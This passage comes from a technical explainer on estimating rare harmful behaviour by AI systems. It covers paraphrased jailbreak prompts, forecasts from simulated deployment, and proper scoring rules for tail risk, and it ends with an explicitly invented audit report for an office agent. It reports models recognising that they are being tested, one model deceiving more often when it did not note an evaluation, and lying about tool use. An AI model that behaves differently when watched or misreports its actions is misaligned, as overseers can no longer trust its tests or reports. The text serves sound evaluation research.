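Picking the worst of 25 paraphrases exaggerates the typical change, and ordinary sampling can't confirm probabilities as low as one in several million. The researchers did use ordinary sampling to confirm that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful responses more readily. But they used StrongREJECT with the same cutoff as *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so some of the responses counted as harmful may be false alarms.

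If the original prompt and its 25 paraphrases were equally common, Llama's average probability of a harmful response would be at least 1.1%. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would estimate 1 in 7.7 million. More samples of the original would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 1.1%.

### Forecasts from simulated deployment

Evaluators can get closer to users' wording by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. A language model grader then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with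 the new model and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those from the simulation.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts were right about the direction 84% of the time. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

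| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, but they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation therefore seems most useful for detecting changes, which is what a developer most needs before a release.

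The researchers updated their method after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results, so these forecasts were not made entirely in advance. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI had forecast that 99.9534% of responses would not violate the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. The update lowered the forecast to 36.5, further from the observed 63.4.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the conversations were matched, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Changes in the conversations alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

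When the researchers started from less suitable conversations, taken from a public collection of 2023 and 2024 chats called WildChat, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still accurate enough to give outside evaluators a rough estimate.

Comparing forecasts with rates after release does not test the judge. A judge that missed half of all harassment before release would probably miss half of it afterwards too, so the forecast would look accurate.

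The method can also miss rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). Their search of about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour could reliably detect only those that occurred at least once in about 35,000 conversations. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, but point out that this won't help if a new capability creates failures that old conversations can't trigger.

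### When the mix of cases changes

If deployment has a different mix of cases from testing, evaluators can weight each group's test results by its share of deployment, as in the earlier estimate of 0.81% for an office agent with more hazardous tasks. This works only if the risk within each group stays the same. Suppose half of the hazardous tasks involve sharing files, with an unsafe rate of 1%, and half involve deleting them, with a rate of 6.6%. The forecaster gives both a forecast of 1.05%, so evaluators see only the average rate of 3.8%. If deletions grow to 90% of hazardous tasks in deployment, the group's rate rises to about 6%, although no individual task has become riskier. Weights based on the forecasts can't correct this error because the forecasts haven't changed, but evaluators could correct it if they had recorded the type of task.

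The risk of a given task can also change, for example when a company gives the agent a new tool. Reweighting old cases can't show how the risk has changed. It also fails for kinds of task that never appeared in the test, because there are no results to weight.

Users also adapt. If they find and share wording that gets a harmful answer, the rate for the Llama request could rise from about 1% towards 28% even if the model stays the same. People may also give harder tasks to a more capable agent. Deployment simulation captures little of this, because the conversations come from users of the earlier model and the new model writes only one response. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but they warn against assuming that the method would still work after a large change in what models can do.

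Even without a new model, traffic changes over time. In the same study, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. The variation is a good reason to use recent conversations and to leave a wider margin than sampling error alone would suggest.

### Models that recognise tests

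Applying a calibrated forecast to deployment assumes that the calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping cases between the two sets would make no statistical difference. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test breaks this assumption, even if the tasks are identical.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by having GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own earlier work and classify each as a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. This shows that the model can easily identify tests when asked, but not that it noticed them while working.

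The model's reasoning provides more direct evidence. In evaluations designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in such an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples. According to AEI, GPT-5 also deceived more often when it did not note that it was being evaluated. This correlation may not be causal, since the scenarios that the model failed to recognise as evaluations may have differed in other ways.

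A hypothetical version of the office agent shows how large the effect could be. Suppose it recognises 90% of test episodes and has an unsafe rate of 0.05% in those and 2.05% in the rest. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2.05% = 0.25%.

If it mistakes only 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate in deployment is

0.05 × 0.05% + 0.95 × 2.05% = 1.95%,

almost eight times as high. The corrected forecasts would still pass on the test set, where the agent recognises just as many episodes as in the calibration sample.

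Evaluators can correct for test recognition by reweighting episodes only if they can tell which ones the model recognised as tests, and only if it failed to recognise some. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and if it recognises every test, there are no unrecognised episodes to give more weight. The direction of the error is also uncertain, because a model might take an obvious test less seriously and behave worse than it would in deployment.

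More realistic tests are a better remedy. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate tool responses, with access to the original code and records of earlier tool use. When a model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, it made this mistake only 11.6% of the time. The result is promising, though a different model might notice clues that this one missed.

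### Which errors more data reduces

More test cases reduce chance variation, but they can make a biased estimate look more reliable. If the office evaluators ran two million episodes with the same judge, the 95% interval for the unsafe rate would narrow to between 0.24% and 0.26%. Given the judge errors assumed earlier, the true rate is 0.22%, which is outside that interval.

| Source of error | Effect of more cases from the same test | Data that would help |
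|---|---|---|
| Few unsafe events | Reduces the error | More cases, or sampling that favours risky ones |
| False alarms | None | Human review of flagged cases |
| Missed harms | None | Human labels for unflagged cases and for many kinds of known harm |
| A changed mix of known tasks | Makes the rate for each group more precise, but doesn't show the new mix | Recent records of what users ask for |
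| Changed risk for a given forecast | None | Outcomes from recent use, with the features that distinguish the cases |
| Recognition of tests | None | Tests that the model can't tell from real use, and outcomes from deployment |

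## Scoring and reporting a tail estimate

Calibration checks test one forecaster at a time. If a developer and an outside auditor forecast the same office episodes differently and both pass, the checks don't show whose forecasts are better. A scoring rule can rank them by giving each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks first.

### Proper scoring rules

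A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a lower penalty by reporting something other than what they believe. Let S(F, y) be the penalty for forecast F when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if, for every pair of distributions F and G,

average of S(G, Y) ≤ average of S(F, Y) when Y follows G.

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G.

The simplest example is the Brier score for a yes/no event, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome (1 or 0). If the true probability is q, the average penalty is

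q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest at p = q. When events are rare, the first term dominates, and no forecaster can reduce it. Suppose the office agent's true unsafe rates are 0.063% for routine tasks and 3.8% for hazardous ones. Forecasts equal to those rates have an average Brier score of 0.00243. The original forecasts score 0.00247. A forecaster who gives every task a zero chance of harm scores 0.00250, only 3% worse than the correct forecasts.

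The CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The tail-weighted CRPS from the wind study, also called the threshold-weighted CRPS, keeps only the part of this integral above the danger threshold t. This is the same as moving every outcome below t, and all the forecast probability there, up to t before scoring. A forecast that puts probability above t still receives a penalty when the task ends safely, and the penalty grows with the distance beyond t. Allen, Bhend and colleagues show that the score therefore reflects both occurrence and severity. The threshold-weighted score can't distinguish forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so *Beyond the record* (2026), which applies it to AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes, treats the ordinary CRPS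 as still necessary.

A good score doesn't replace the calibration checks. Wessel and colleagues point out that a more informative forecast can score better even if it is miscalibrated, as the logistic forecasts did in the European rainfall study.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated the seemingly natural practice of judging forecasts of disaster only by the disasters that occurred. They compared three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each outcome. The second always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes. The third, the "extremist", knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast.

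| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Scoring only the cases with the highest outcomes ranks the extremist first. The threshold-weighted score uses all cases and ranks the forecasters correctly, though the first two forecasters' scores are very close.

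Selecting cases by outcome makes a proper score improper. If only exceedances count, the best strategy is to put all the forecast probability above the threshold. An auditor rewards this strategy by reviewing only incidents and asking whether the forecasts gave enough warning. Selecting cases by their forecast doesn't cause this problem, so the auditor can examine all tasks with a forecast above 1%, including those that ended well.

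Lerch and colleagues found that the problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but rare harm usually isn't. Single-number forecasts have the same problem, and *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar weighted remedy.

Weighting a score towards the tail doesn't make up for a lack of tail data. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues tested whether scores could be used to distinguish a normal distribution from a heavier-tailed one when only about five outcomes fell in the tail region. For extreme thresholds, tests based on the unweighted logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than tests based on the weighted scores, because the unweighted score also used outcomes outside the tail.

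### Why a good score can't guarantee a correct tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a more basic limit. A forecast with the wrong tail can have an average score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution, G. This holds for any proper scoring rule with finite average scores, provided the possible forecasts include some H with a heavier tail than G, and all mixtures of G and H. A forecast's tail is wrong if its upper limit differs from G's, or if the ratio of its tail probabilities to G's doesn't settle at a finite, positive number as the threshold rises.

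The proof mixes a small share λ of H into G. Brehmer and Strokorb show that this worsens the average score by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × C,

where C is the average cost of forecasting G when H is true. As λ shrinks, the cost goes to zero. But the tail of H is heavier, so beyond some point even a tiny share of it dominates the forecast.

Suppose an agent's losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1,000. A forecaster gives that distribution a weight of 9,999 in 10,000 and gives the rest to a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of losing more than x thousand dollars is 1/(1 + x)². The forecast chance of losing more than $20,000 is about 110 times too high, and the chance of losing more than $30,000 is about a million times too high. Yet the forecast's average CRPS is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent above the best possible average, $500. The penalty would be the same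 if the truth and the forecast changed places, so CRPS also barely penalizes a forecast that misses a real one-in-10,000 source of huge losses.

The result also covers weighted scores, and Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) had already proved it for the weighted CRPS in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*. They also compare a forecaster who roughly doubles the true extreme values with one who halves them, and conclude that the CRPS can't distinguish the two. In their example with a fairly light tail, the formula gives about 0.79 for doubling, 0.68 for halving and 0.58 for a perfect forecast, so the forecaster who understates the extremes scores better than the one who overstates them.

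Using several scoring rules at once doesn't help. Allen and colleagues proved that if a collection of proper scores always kept a minimum gap between the scores of the true distribution G and every heavier-tailed forecast, its largest penalty for forecasting G would be infinite whenever one of those heavier-tailed distributions was the truth. Such a collection couldn't rank imperfect forecasters, which is the main purpose of scoring.

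Scores can still be useful at a fixed threshold. A strictly proper score gives the true distribution a better average than any particular wrong one, although the gap may be too small to detect. Brehmer and Strokorb note that less extreme properties, such as high quantiles, are easier to score. An evaluator can use the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare two forecasters above 80, but a good result is weak evidence of accuracy far beyond the data. The evaluator should also choose the threshold beforehand, since Taillardat and colleagues found that changing it could change the ranking.

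In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) avoid the limit by dividing each of the k largest observations by a cutoff, the (k+1)th largest, and scoring these ratios against the tail that each forecaster's model implies. The cutoff rises as the sample grows, so the comparison moves further into the tail. The method requires heavy, unbounded tails, so it might suit financial losses but not a severity score that stops at 100.

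### Scoring very small probabilities

Researchers who develop estimation methods often test them on events whose true probability q they know. They can then compare each estimate p with q, but the usual losses work badly. If q is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while estimating 10% as 10.1% has a squared error a million times larger. Losses based on logarithms give equal relative errors the same penalty, but they are infinite or undefined when the estimate is zero, as it often is for rare events.

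Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

B = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when p = 0. The parameter α controls how much more heavily the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates. Multiplying each loss by q^(α − 2) before averaging across events makes a twofold error count almost the same at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. An optional further weight gives the rarest events more influence.

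Suppose the true probability q is 1 in a million, and one method estimates 2 in a million while another estimates 1 in 2 million. With α = 2 and ε small enough to ignore, the weighted loss for an estimate p is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1. The loss is 0.5 + ln 2 − 1 = 0.193 for the overestimate and 2 − ln 2 − 1 = 0.307 for the underestimate.

| α | Twofold overestimate | Twofold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
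| 0 (squared error) | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.307 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.833 |

The penalties are equal at α = 1.5. Parulekar and Liu suggest that value for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

In their experiments, changing α reversed the ranking of their splitting method and the best extrapolation method. The table gives average losses over eight input distributions.

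| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Extrapolation, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Extrapolation, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,020 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,550 | 857 |

The extrapolation method tends to overestimate, which is penalised only lightly at α = 2. The splitting method sometimes produces severe underestimates, and these dominate its average. The splitting method's advantage at α = 1.5 is less secure than it appears in the table. The "true" probabilities of the rarest events were each estimated from about four occurrences, and when Parulekar and Liu removed the noisiest of these probabilities, the splitting method no longer won consistently.

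Anyone who uses the loss should fix both α and ε before seeing results. At α = 2, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 990 if ε is a thousandth of q, but only about 95 if ε is a hundredth of q. The weights can also reward an uncertain estimator for reporting a value other than the average of q. If q is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, its average is about 1 in 20,000, but at α = 1.5 reporting 1 in 100,000 gives the lowest expected weighted loss.

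The SPB loss helps researchers choose a method on a benchmark, but it can't score the final estimate for a new model, because nobody knows the true probability. An auditor therefore has to judge that estimate by how the evaluators produced it.

### A report on the office agent

The report below contains the information an auditor should ask for. The whole example is invented, including the test results and dates. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

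| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and population | One episode per task, with tasks drawn at random from the company's expected mix (95% routine, 5% hazardous) |
| Threshold | Severity above 80. The evaluators fixed this and the release limit on 3 August 2026, before scoring any episode |
| Calibration sample | 20,000 episodes, 50 flagged as unsafe |
| Test set | 20,000 other episodes, 46 flagged as unsafe |
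| Flagged rate, both samples | 0.24% (0.19% to 0.29%) |
| Judge error | Reviewers confirmed 77 of the 96 flags. The judge caught 180 of 200 known harmful episodes |
| Unsafe rate after allowing for judge error | 0.21% (0.17% to 0.27%) |
| Occurrence ratio on the test set | Before correction: 2.3 (1.7 to 3.1). After: 0.92 (0.67 to 1.2) |
| Severity check on the test set | Before correction: p = 0.04. After: p = 0.77 |
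| Brier score on the test set | 1.4% lower after correction |
| Method | PostTail at 80, with a = b in the occurrence map, one severity map for all tasks and λ = 0.9 |
| Weights | All equal to 1, because the evaluators sampled at random |
| Observed range | Rates of scores above 80, and of the worst fifth of the predicted tail |
| Beyond the data | No episode scored above 98, a second level fixed in advance. The upper bound is about 1 in 12,000. The evaluators report no extrapolated probability |

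The evaluators can combine both samples to estimate the overall rate because that rate doesn't depend on the fitted maps. The calibration checks use only the test set. The test set had 5, 4, 9, 13 and 15 exceedances in the successive fifths of the original predicted tail, from mildest to worst. The original forecasts implied that each fifth would hold 20% of the exceedances. The worst fifth held 33%, and the corrected forecasts implied 38%.

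An auditor should still question two entries. The reviewers rejected 18 of the 22 flags on routine tasks, so the evaluators should refit the maps to the reviewed scores before relying on forecasts for particular tasks. The judge's 90% sensitivity is based on known kinds of harm and may be lower for others.

### Three release limits

With a limit of 0.5%, the agent passes for the tested population because the whole interval is below the limit. But the margin for deployment is small. The upper end of the interval would reach 0.5% if the rate in deployment were about 1.9 times the tested rate, and OpenAI's forecasts from simulated deployment were often wrong by at least that much. The central estimate would also reach the limit if hazardous tasks grew from 5% to about 12% of the total.

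If the limit is 0.25%, the result is inconclusive, because the estimate of 0.21% is below the limit but the interval extends above it. If the estimate stayed the same, the evaluators would need about 90,000 episodes in total before the interval excluded 0.25%, though sampling more hazardous tasks could cut that number by more than half. They should decide before the test whether an inconclusive result blocks the release, because afterwards the developer has a reason to treat 0.21% as a pass.

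The agent clearly fails a limit of 0.01%, because even the lower end of the interval is 17 times that. The company might then propose to release it for routine tasks only. Reviewers confirmed four unsafe outcomes in 38,000 routine episodes, which gives a rate of about 0.012% after allowing for missed harms, with an interval from 0.003% to 0.03%. This interval includes the limit, so the result is inconclusive too. A new sample of about 33,000 routine episodes with no confirmed unsafe outcomes could show that the rate is below 0.01%, but the chance of getting that result is only about 3% if the true rate is 0.012%.
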